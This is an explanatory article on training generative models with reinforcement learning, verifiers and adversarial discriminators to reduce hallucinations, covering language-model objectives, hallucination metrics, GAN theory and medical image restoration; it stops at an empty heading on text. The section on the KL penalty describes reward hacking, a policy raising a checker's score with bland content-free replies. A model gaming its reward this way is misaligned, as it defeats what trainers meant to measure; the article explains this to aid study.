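# Using reinforcement learning or adversarial training to reduce factual errors in generative models

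## What does it mean to train a generative model against factual errors?

A generative model, such as a chatbot, summariser or image generator, learns from a large collection of text or images to produce new examples of the same kind. Most of its output is fluent or realistic, but some is false. A factual error, often called a hallucination, is output presented as fact that is false or unsupported by its source or the available evidence. One group of methods aims to reduce these errors by training the model further with a checker. The checker scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

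*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of these factual errors. Asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. The title sounds plausible for his field, but both the title and the year are wrong. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave another title and placed it at MIT in 2007. Another prompt asked for Kalai's birthday only if the model knew it, and three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong.

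Adding the correct title to the training text could have prevented such an answer, but it would fix only one fact about one person. A more general remedy is a training signal that falls whenever the title disagrees with the record, but not when the model replies "I don't know". This requires a person or program to compare answers with the record many thousands of times, and the model will learn from the incorrect comparisons as readily as from the correct ones.

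### Errors against a source and errors against the world

A checker compares a summary or translation with the document the user supplied, and an answer to an open question with the world, or whatever evidence about the world it can find. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call agreement with the source *faithfulness* and agreement with world knowledge *factuality*.

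Their examples come from news summaries. One article states that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the generated summary gives the year as 2021. Ji and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination because the summary contradicts its source. Another article says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year, and its summary adds that China has already started clinical trials, though the article does not mention China. This is an extrinsic hallucination, a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true. Ji and colleagues note that such additions can help a reader, though most researchers treat them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. A summary that repeats a mistake in its source is false even though it is faithful to the source.

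The vocabulary shifted with chatbots. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for answers that contradict the user's prompt, such as counting two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, and "extrinsic" for answers that contradict the training data or external reality. A true remark that is missing from the source is therefore extrinsic in the older usage but not a hallucination in the newer one. The phrases "error against the source" and "error against the world" avoid this confusion. A checker needs only the source to find the first kind of error, but finding the second kind requires someone to first write a reference answer or retrieve documents, and those can be incomplete or wrong.

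### Why prediction rewards likelihood

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Its score improves as it assigns more probability to the text that people actually wrote. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language, whose overall distribution it must approximate. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a pet's birthday or the exact title of a little-cited dissertation doesn't follow one. The model's best prediction is then something of the right type, such as a date or a title, which can be plausible but false.

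Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by linking generation to a classification task. Take a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the language model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

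where err_class is the share of statements that this sorting gets wrong, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which is small after ordinary pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because every correct date has 364 wrong ones beside it. So where the facts have no learnable pattern, generation errors must follow. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the training text contains no errors whatever. A model that always outputs "I don't know" escapes the bound's sting, but it is useless as a model of language.

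The proof applies to any model that fits a probability distribution to examples, not only to those that predict one word at a time. In principle, this includes image generators, whose training rewards pictures that resemble the examples but has no term for whether a bridge has the right number of arches. Later training could in theory correct such errors, although it often rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance.

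### Policy, reward and checker

Reinforcement learning trains a generative model to produce outputs that score well, rather than to predict what people wrote. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard set-up. The model is treated as a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The *reward* is a number that an output receives during training. For language models it usually applies to the whole answer, so a long biography gets a single number. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it.

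The number can come from several kinds of checker. A *reward model* is a network that learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. In the usual formulation, due to Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

so a lead of one point in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. What people prefer need not be true. A *discriminator* learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and its verdict pushes the generator towards output that passes for real. It has no access to the facts either, only to the look of real examples.

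A *verifier* is a program or model that checks an output against a reference answer, a source or retrieved evidence. It comes closest to what the dissertation question needs. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes one for a test of short factual questions. A prompted ChatGPT model compares each answer with the reference answer and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". This is among the easiest kinds of verification. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports two disagreements with the grader in a hand check of 300 graded answers. Still, OpenAI estimates that around 3% of the test itself is in error, for instance because a question is ambiguous or websites conflict. OpenAI built the grader for testing, but the same comparison can supply a reward for training.

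Longer answers have no reference answer to match. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, retrieve web documents related to the prompt and the answer, then use a second language model to look for contradictions between the answer and the documents. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. An answer can therefore still receive a reward of 1 if it contains a false statement that the documents don't cover. Chen and colleagues call their reward a proxy for correctness, and every other checker described here is also a proxy.

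### The objective and the pull of the starting model

Most of the methods share one objective. For prompts x and answers y, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

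The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the current policy's answers. The second is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were improbable under the starting model π_ref. The coefficient β sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward. With a smaller β, the policy can move further from π_ref to increase its reward.

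The penalty is needed because the reward measures only part of what makes a reply good. A checker that looks only for contradictions will give 1 to a bland reply with no content, and without the penalty the policy could end up producing little else. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The starting model already writes fluently and follows instructions, and the penalty helps preserve these abilities by discouraging the policy from moving far from that model.

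The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends on nothing but the reward. Some invented numbers show what follows from that. Suppose a model answers the dissertation question correctly 20% of the time, abstains 10% of the time and is wrong in the remaining 70%, and suppose the verifier fails to catch one wrong title that accounts for 10 of those 70 points.

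| Answer | Reward | Starting model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct title | 1 | 20% | 32.2% | 49.5% |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 10% | 16.1% | 24.7% |
| Wrong title, verifier accepts | 1 | 10% | 16.1% | 24.7% |
| Wrong titles, verifier rejects | 0 | 60% | 35.6% | 1.0% |

The total share of wrong titles falls from 70% to about 26%, but the probability of the wrong title that the verifier accepts more than doubles, rising by the same factor as that of the correct title. Lowering β further hardly helps. With a reward of 0 or 1, the limit as β approaches 0 is the starting model restricted to answers that the verifier accepts, and here a quarter of those are false. The method also cannot produce an answer to which the starting model gave zero probability.

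Real training runs do not reach this optimum, and the penalty is not the only thing that limits how far they change the model. Chen and colleagues set β at 0.001 for a model with eight billion parameters and 0.003 for one with four billion. With values this small, the formula implies that rejected answers would have almost no probability at the optimum. But they also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability, which probably did much to limit the change. According to Lambert, many implementations of reinforcement learning for mathematical and other reasoning now omit the penalty.

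### PPO, GRPO and DPO

The formula defines the objective, which an algorithm pursues by making small changes to the model's parameters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers and compares each answer's reward with the reward a second network predicted. The difference is called the *advantage*. PPO makes the answer's words more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also clips each update, so that once a word's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, that word stops contributing to the updates until the next batch.

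Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Suppose four answers to one question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training reinforces the first and last answers and suppresses the middle two. If only one of the four had scored 1, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others would each have had −0.58, so training reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare.

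If all four answers score 0, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however much it needs to improve. Every word in an answer also receives the same advantage. When the reward is all-or-nothing, training on a biography with one wrong date and nine accurate sentences makes all ten sentences less likely, and only averaging over many samples can isolate the date as the error. Lambert also describes a subtler bias. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. Some variants skip the division for that reason, but they then learn less from the rare correct answer to a hard question.

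Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a different route to the same objective. Its data are fixed pairs, each with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Solving the formula for the optimal policy backwards shows that the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The policy can therefore stand in for its own reward model, and training minimises

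$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build such pairs for factual accuracy, as a baseline for their own method, Chen and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt, computed the share of correct claims in each, and paired the two answers with the widest gap. They required the two lengths to differ by less than 10%, since otherwise the pairs might have taught the model about length. A known weakness of DPO is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Both can become less probable, provided the worse one falls further, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has checked. Lambert regards the practical effect of this as poorly understood.

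DPO in its basic form is *offline* training, because the answers exist before training begins and the checker runs over them once. PPO and GRPO are *on-policy*, or nearly so, because the checker scores fresh answers from the model as it learns. On-policy training takes far more compute. Retrieval and verification can also hold up the entire run, so Chen and colleagues collected documents for every prompt in advance. If training removes one kind of false claim and another takes its place, an on-policy checker can penalise the new kind, while a fixed set of pairs has no examples of it. However, the model may also produce answers that the checker wrongly accepts, and training then reinforces them. In the comparisons that Lambert surveys, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He also cites experiments in which models that learned from their own samples forgot less of their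 earlier abilities than models that imitated a fixed set of answers, which is useful when factual training comes last, on a finished model.

### What the measures count

A long answer is seldom entirely true or entirely false, so researchers split it into *atomic claims*, statements that each carry a single piece of information, and check each one. *Factual precision* is the share of those claims that the evidence supports. *Detail level* is the number of supported claims. A biography with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 75% and a detail level of 15. Cutting it to its five safest claims raises precision to 100% but lowers the detail level to 5, a loss that precision alone doesn't show.

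A model giving short answers can similarly avoid errors by *abstaining*, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. The *hallucination rate* then depends on which questions researchers count in the denominator, and they differ on this. Suppose a model faces ten questions, answers four correctly and three wrongly, and abstains on three. Its hallucination rate is 30% over all ten questions, 43% over the seven it attempted, and 50% over the six it did not answer correctly.

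All three denominators are in use. For short answers, Chen and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all questions. For long answers, they use the same name for one minus factual precision, which is a share of claims. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* reports the share of correct answers among attempted questions, and subtracting that share from one gives the second version. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use the third in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions from fields such as law and health. They divide wrong answers by all that were wrong, partly correct or missing. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its models show how much the choice matters. The smaller GPT-5 reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24%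 right and 75% wrong.

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The newer model makes about a third as many errors as the older one by the first count. By the second, more than half of the answers it gives are still wrong, and its lead shrinks to 22 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the first matters to someone who wants few falsehoods overall, and the second to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

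A falling rate therefore need not mean that a model has learned any facts. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), which compares answers about people, places and other entities with reference descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the description in 38.80% of cases. Their hallucination rates over all questions were 30.00% and 58.67%, a difference entirely due to Llama abstaining more often. The third definition can mislead in the other direction, by making false answers seem more common than they are. Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The rate applies only to the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 49% of the whole test falsely.

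## Can a discriminator that tells real from generated images teach accuracy?

A discriminator needs neither reference answers nor retrieved documents, so it is easy to build wherever real examples are plentiful, as with photographs and scans. But it can teach accuracy only to the extent that outputs that look real are also correct. For images, a fairly exact theory describes how much realism and accuracy can diverge.

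### The adversarial game and its solution

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z). The discriminator D gives any image x a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Both train on the same quantity, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers:

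$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

The discriminator's score acts as a reward, but the way it scores images keeps changing as the generator improves. Because pixel values are continuous, the generator also learns in which direction to change each pixel to raise its score. Words are discrete, so they can't provide this information as directly.

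To find the best discriminator for a fixed generator, write p_g for the distribution of generated images. Each image x then contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log\left(1-D(x)\right)$$

to V. Since D can take a different value at every image, one can maximise each contribution separately. Setting the derivative p_data/D − p_g/(1−D) to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

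Suppose one street scene makes up 2% of the real images and 6% of the generated ones. The best discriminator, D*, outputs 2/(2+6) = 0.25 for it, and the generator can do better by producing it less often. Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. The generator therefore does best when p_g equals p_data, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image.

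This solution does not constrain which image goes with which input. Imagine a generator that sharpens 100 blurred scans, 30 of them from patients with tumours. One version draws tumours in those 30 scans, while another omits them there and draws them in the scans of 30 healthy patients. If tumours are equally common in every kind of anatomy, the two sets of sharpened scans have the same distribution, and even the best discriminator cannot tell either set from real scans. The generator only has to get the proportions right, much as a pretrained language model can approximate the distribution of birthdays without being able to give any particular person's birthday.

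In practice, training often fails even to match the distribution of real images. The proof assumes unlimited network capacity and data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that without these, the two networks can cycle instead of converging, or the generator can collapse to producing only a few outputs. The discriminator's loss may also be a poor guide to how good the images look.

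### Giving the discriminator the input

The obvious repair is to show the discriminator the input and output together, so that it can judge the match. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, trained such a *conditional* discriminator on pairs of an input x and an output y:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cGAN}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\log D(x,y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\log\left(1-D(x,G(x,z))\right)\right].$$

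The derivation goes through as before. Real and generated pairs contain the same inputs, so the probability of the input cancels, and the best discriminator becomes

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)+p_g(y\mid x)}.$$

With a conditional discriminator, the generator has to match the range of real outputs for each input. A generator that moved tumours from sick patients to healthy ones would fail this test if the blurred scans showed who was sick. But if a blurred scan leaves a 30% chance of a tumour, the generator does best by drawing one 30% of the time. The discriminator therefore rewards the generator for using all the information in the input and for making well-calibrated guesses about the rest.

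Isola and colleagues tested the difference on street scenes. They gave a model a map that labelled each region as road, car, tree and so on, and the model generated a photograph to fit it. They then ran a separate recognition network on the generated photographs and counted the pixels whose recognised label matched the map.

| Training loss | Pixels with the right label |
|---|---|
| Pixel error alone | 42% |
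| Unconditional discriminator alone | 22% |
| Conditional discriminator alone | 57% |
| Pixel error + unconditional discriminator | 64% |
| Pixel error + conditional discriminator | 66% |
| Real photographs | 80% |

With the unconditional discriminator alone, the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the map. Conditioning the discriminator on the map raised the score from 22% to 57%. Adding a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the real photograph brought the unconditional version to 64%, within two points of the conditional version with the same addition. So the paired photograph can tie output to input almost as well as a discriminator that receives both. The score also favours sharp images, because the recognition network learned from real photographs. This probably explains why pixel error alone, which gives reasonable but blurry pictures, did so badly.

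The conditional discriminator in these experiments also evaluated less than the formula suggests, because it scored patches of 70 × 70 pixels one at a time and averaged the results. Isola and colleagues describe it as a kind of texture or style loss. When they enlarged the patch to cover the whole image, the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 66% to 42%.

### Tumours that appear and vanish

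In a medical scan, a plausible texture in the wrong place can change a diagnosis. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) designed an experiment to demonstrate this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. The task was to translate one type of brain MRI, Flair, into another, T1. They started with 1,700 synthetic image slices, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour images among the T1 training examples from 0% to 100% in 11 steps.

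They trained three kinds of model at each step, 33 in all. One was CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images. Its discriminator receives only the translated image, and a second generator translates it back to Flair, with a penalty if the round trip does not restore the original:

$$\left|\,f_{b,a}(f_{a,b}(a)) - a\,\right|.$$

The Flair images for CycleGAN were always half healthy and half tumour, so the Flair and T1 collections had the same proportion of tumour images only when half of the T1 images showed tumours. The proportions differed most when 0% or 100% of the T1 images did. The other two kinds of model learned from paired Flair and T1 images. One used a conditional discriminator, and the other had no discriminator and used only pixel error.

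CycleGAN changed the diagnosis most. When the T1 collection contained more tumours, a separate classifier labelled more of the translated scans as showing a tumour, whether or not the patient had one. The model removed tumours from sick patients' scans when none of the T1 examples had them, and added tumours to healthy patients' scans when all of the examples did. The round-trip penalty did not prevent this, because a generator can encode the information needed to reconstruct the original scan without keeping the tumour visible in the translated one.

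The models with a conditional discriminator gave more stable diagnoses, but their pixel error still varied with the share of tumour images in the training data, and in the sample images tumours grew as that share rose. This happened even for patients whose translated scans the classifier always labelled correctly. Models trained on pixel error alone gave the least biased translations. Their one large failure came when a model trained without tumour images had to translate a tumour. Models trained only on tumour images could still translate healthy scans, which Cohen and colleagues attributed to the healthy tissue around every tumour.

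They recommended that doctors not interpret such translated images directly without proper tools to verify the translation. They did not object to using the images as extra training data for other models.

The experiment shows that matching a distribution can add or remove a tumour, but not how often this would happen in a hospital. Cohen and colleagues call their opening example a caricature. The classifier used in place of a doctor was right only 80% of the time, and the mismatch between the Flair and T1 collections affected only CycleGAN, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. There is little doubt about the mechanism, though, because it follows from the solution to the GAN objective. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) still cites the result as a concrete example of the danger.

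### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that, in general, no loss can produce images that are both realistic and accurate. They consider restoration tasks, in which an algorithm receives a degraded image Y (blurred, noisy or too small) and produces an estimate X̂ of the original X. The result requires that the degradation has destroyed information, so that several originals fit the same Y.

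*Distortion* is the average difference between the estimate and the original, E[Δ(X, X̂)], for whatever measure of difference Δ one prefers. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the algorithm's outputs, taken as a collection, resemble real images. Blau and Michaeli measure it by a divergence d(p_X, p_X̂) between the two distributions, with 0 for a perfect match. If d is the total variation distance d_TV, it has a direct meaning. An ideal judge who receives one image, equally likely to be real or restored, guesses its origin correctly with probability

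$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X}).$$

This judge is a perfect unconditional discriminator. The best realism available at a given distortion D is then

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X\mid Y}} d(p_X,p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(X,\hat X)\right]\le D.$$

The theorem is that P(D) never rises as D grows and that it is convex, provided d is convex in its second argument, as the usual divergences are. The first half follows almost immediately, because allowing more distortion only widens the choice of algorithms. The theorem matters because of a companion result about the low-distortion end of the curve. If only one algorithm minimises the distortion, its outputs either fail to match the real distribution or stop matching it after some arbitrarily small change to the problem. Choosing a better Δ doesn't avoid this, although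 in Blau and Michaeli's tests the tradeoff was milder for measures that capture similarity of content. Because P(D) is convex, the tradeoff is most severe at the extremes, so an algorithm that is already very accurate must give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy.

Suppose a spot is a tumour (1) with probability 0.3 given the scan and harmless (0) otherwise, and that every scan in the collection is equally ambiguous. The estimate with the least squared error is the average, 0.3. Its expected error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, but it looks like no real image, because a real spot is either 0 or 1. Drawing a tumour 30% of the time gives a collection that looks exactly like the real one, but the expected error is the chance of a mismatch, 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Always drawing the more likely outcome, a harmless spot, gives an expected error of 0.3, which is between the other two.

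| Output | Squared error | Ideal judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| A faint spot of strength 0.3 | 0.21 | 100% |
| Never a tumour | 0.30 | 65% |
| A tumour in 30% of outputs, at random | 0.42 | 50% |

Among 100 such patients, the random draw invents a tumour in about 21 healthy people and erases one in about 21 sick people. No discriminator can tell these images from real ones, even if it also sees the scan. The faint spot, which is the image equivalent of "I don't know", is the only one of these outputs that an ideal discriminator always identifies as generated.

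That the error exactly doubled is no accident. Drawing from the true range of possibilities gives an X̂ that is independent of X once the scan is known but has the same mean and variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(X-\hat X)^2\mid Y\right] = \text{Var}(X\mid Y)+\text{Var}(\hat X\mid Y) = 2\,\text{Var}(X\mid Y),$$

while the least possible error is Var(X | Y) itself. Blau and Michaeli conclude that perfect realism never has to cost more than a factor of two in mean squared error. On the logarithmic scale that engineers use for pixel error, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), that is a loss of about 3 decibels.

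An algorithm can often match the distribution of real images without doubling the error. Suppose that half the scans carry a 10% chance of a tumour and half a 90% chance. The least possible error is 0.09, and drawing tumours at random with these probabilities doubles it to 0.18. An algorithm that draws a tumour in every 90% scan and in no 10% scan would show tumours in half its outputs, which is the true proportion, and its error would be only 0.10. If it instead drew tumours only in the 10% scans, the proportion would still be right, but the error would rise to 0.90. An unconditional discriminator scores these two algorithms equally. A conditional discriminator rejects both, including the more accurate one, because 10% of real patients with 90% scans have no tumour and its outputs never reflect that. It accepts only the random draw, with its error of 0.18.

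*Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) reaches a related conclusion by treating hallucination as uncertainty about the restored image. Under this definition, higher perceptual quality brings more hallucination, particularly in high dimensions, and the tradeoff between perception and distortion follows from this. Compression has the same problem because a decoder must also fill in what the file left out. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli added a realism constraint to Shannon's classical formula for the least distortion at a given file size.

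### What a paired loss restrains

Practitioners have a reasonable reply to all this. Few of them train an image restorer on a discriminator alone. They add a reconstruction loss, which compares each output with the true original:

$$\ell_{\text{gen}} = \ell_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}}.$$

In the example of the 10% and 90% scans, the added term would favor the good algorithm among the realistic ones, which a discriminator alone could not do. Blau and Michaeli recommend this paired loss as a principled way to approach their bound. They trained networks to remove heavy noise from images of handwritten digits. As they raised λ from 0 to 0.3, the restored digits went from blurry but accurate to sharp but inaccurate. One network's output looked almost as realistic as digits drawn at random with no regard to the input, and had much less distortion. The paired loss therefore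 restrains invention, but changing λ only trades accuracy against realism and cannot remove the conflict between them. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 published methods for enlarging photographs, none combined the best realism with the lowest distortion. The mean squared error of the most realistic methods was nearly double that of the most accurate ones.

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN to quadruple the resolution of reduced-resolution CT scans, then tested its output for hallucinations. The training loss added an adversarial term, weighted at only 0.001, to the squared error against the true scan. The test slides a window across the restored and true scans and compares the two patches at each level of detail. It flags the restored patch if the two patches stop agreeing at too coarse a level. The researchers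 set this threshold using hallucinations they had marked after consulting a medical officer.

The test flagged 3.7% of the GAN's 12,032 patches on scans like those in its training data, and 6.5% on scans that the scanner's software had sharpened. In one restored scan, one loop of bowel had become two. In another, some fatty tissue appeared as air, which radiologists look for because it can be a sign of a medical problem. A more advanced GAN had clearly lower pixel error on both sets of scans, yet the test flagged slightly more of its patches, 4.2% and 7.5%. Kc and colleagues could not tell whether the advanced GAN produced more false features or the test raised more false alarms.

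These percentages count patches where the model smoothed away detail as well as patches where it invented detail. The test flagged 37% to 39% of patches from simple interpolation, which blurs and has no learned detail to add. All the test scans and the five images used to set the threshold came from one patient. Kc and colleagues did not train a version without the paired loss, so the figures measure the errors that remain in a heavily paired GAN, but not how much the pairing helped.

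### Why invented detail is hard to measure

Penalising invented detail requires a measure that responds to it. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes artefacts that are visible in the restored image itself from details that look reasonable but disagree with the original. Only a comparison with the original exposes the second kind, because the degraded input may be equally consistent with the detail's presence and absence. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes an accelerated MRI experiment in which researchers pasted details from one brain scan into another in ways that left the simulated measurements almost unchanged. The network's reconstruction generally resembled the scan without the detail, so if a patient really had such a detail, the reconstruction would usually omit it.

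Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to produce test images in *HalluGen*. They steered a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step, to insert false structures at chosen places in brain scans. The dataset has 4,350 images from 1,450 scan slices. A third contain false structures that contradict the measured data, a third contain false structures that agree with it, and the rest are ordinary reconstructions. The structures that agreed with the data had an error of 0.003 against the measured data, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary reconstructions, although their error against the true image was nearly twice as large (0.041 compared with 0.022). A check based only on the measured data would therefore have rated the false structures as more accurate. Kim and colleagues deliberately searched for such structures, so the results show that they can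 pass this check, but not how often restoration models produce them unprompted.

People do not find these errors easily either. Two experts who viewed the altered scans mixed with ordinary reconstructions identified them with 50.5% accuracy, no better than chance. When two experts marked hallucinated regions in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If specialists disagree this much about what is false, it is unclear what a reward model for medical images should learn from.

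In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to rate hallucination in 540 enlarged everyday photographs, each shown beside its original. They compared the ratings with automatic measures by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.162 for PSNR, 0.083 for LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and −0.008 for MUSIQ, which rates how good an image looks without using the original. A reward built from any of these measures would therefore have had little connection with what the raters called hallucination.

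Their own measure reached 0.618. A vision-language model writes short questions and answers about the objects, lettering, colours and textures in the original image, then measures how much less probable each answer becomes when it sees the enlarged version instead. A large drop means lost or altered content. The model also writes questions about the enlarged version and tests them on the original, to find content that the original lacks. A small network trained to predict these scores did slightly better, at 0.659, and needs little enough compute to be used in training. Ryou and colleagues report that fine-tuning on the network's signal, together with an image-quality objective, lowered their hallucination score. But the network was trained to predict that same score, so the reduction is weak evidence that people would notice the improvement.

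### Rewards that penalise invented detail

Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, asked GPT-4o to rate enlarged photographs from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none). They gave it the small input, the enlarged output and the original. On 276 images that 11 people also rated, GPT-4o's ratings were about as far from the human average as an individual rater's were. Their definition of hallucination is lenient by medical standards, since it allows new texture that a viewer would not find out of place.

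GPT-4o is too expensive and awkward to train against directly, so they used a substitute reward. It compares the output with the original using features from DINO, a network that responds to what an image contains, and adds a small bonus from MUSIQ for looking good. They sent the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps of a model called SeeSR. To preserve what the model had already learned, they trained for only 200 steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. SeeSR's average rating rose from 2.99 to 3.85, and that of a second model, PASD, rose from 2.54 to 3.74. On a set of real low-resolution photographs the gains were smaller, from 2.92 to 3.69 for SeeSR and from 2.89 to 3.52 for PASD.

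These gains are probably real, but their size depends on the rater. When Ryou and colleagues gave the same rating instructions to a smaller open model, its scores had a correlation of 0.543 with human judgement. That is much higher than the correlation for older measures, but still far too low for the model to replace human raters.

The variations that Ren and colleagues tried on SeeSR are more informative than the main result because they include practitioners' standard response, which is to combine a paired pixel loss with a reward for realism.

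| Model or reward | PSNR | Appearance (MUSIQ) | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple interpolation | 25.04 | 19.9 | 4.67 |
| SeeSR before training | 23.68 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| DINO features | 23.51 | 62.5 | 3.91 |
| DINO features + MUSIQ | 23.02 | 70.3 | 3.85 |
| Pixel error | 25.94 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Pixel error + MUSIQ | 25.63 | 75.0 | 1.61 |

Simple interpolation gets the best rating because it produces a blur with no invented detail, much as a chatbot that always abstains makes no false claims. Training on pixel error alone reduced hallucination but made the images look much worse. Adding a MUSIQ reward for appearance brought the rating down to 1.61, far below where the model started, even though its pixel error was still lower than before training. Invented lettering or a changed face covers few pixels, so it adds little to the pixel error, while its sharpness raises the MUSIQ score.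 With a weaker MUSIQ reward the rating was 3.38, so the balance between the two terms matters a great deal.

Another approach is to replace the image-quality score with one that is better at detecting flaws. *FinPercep-RM* (2025) presents a reward model that produces a map of local defects alongside its overall score, and trains it together with the restoration model to suppress reward hacking. This should help with distortions that show up as defects, but a sharp, well-drawn detail that was never in the scene has no visible defect to mark. Penalising it still requires the original image, which is available in training but not when someone enlarges a new photograph.

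## What happened when adversarial training was applied to text?

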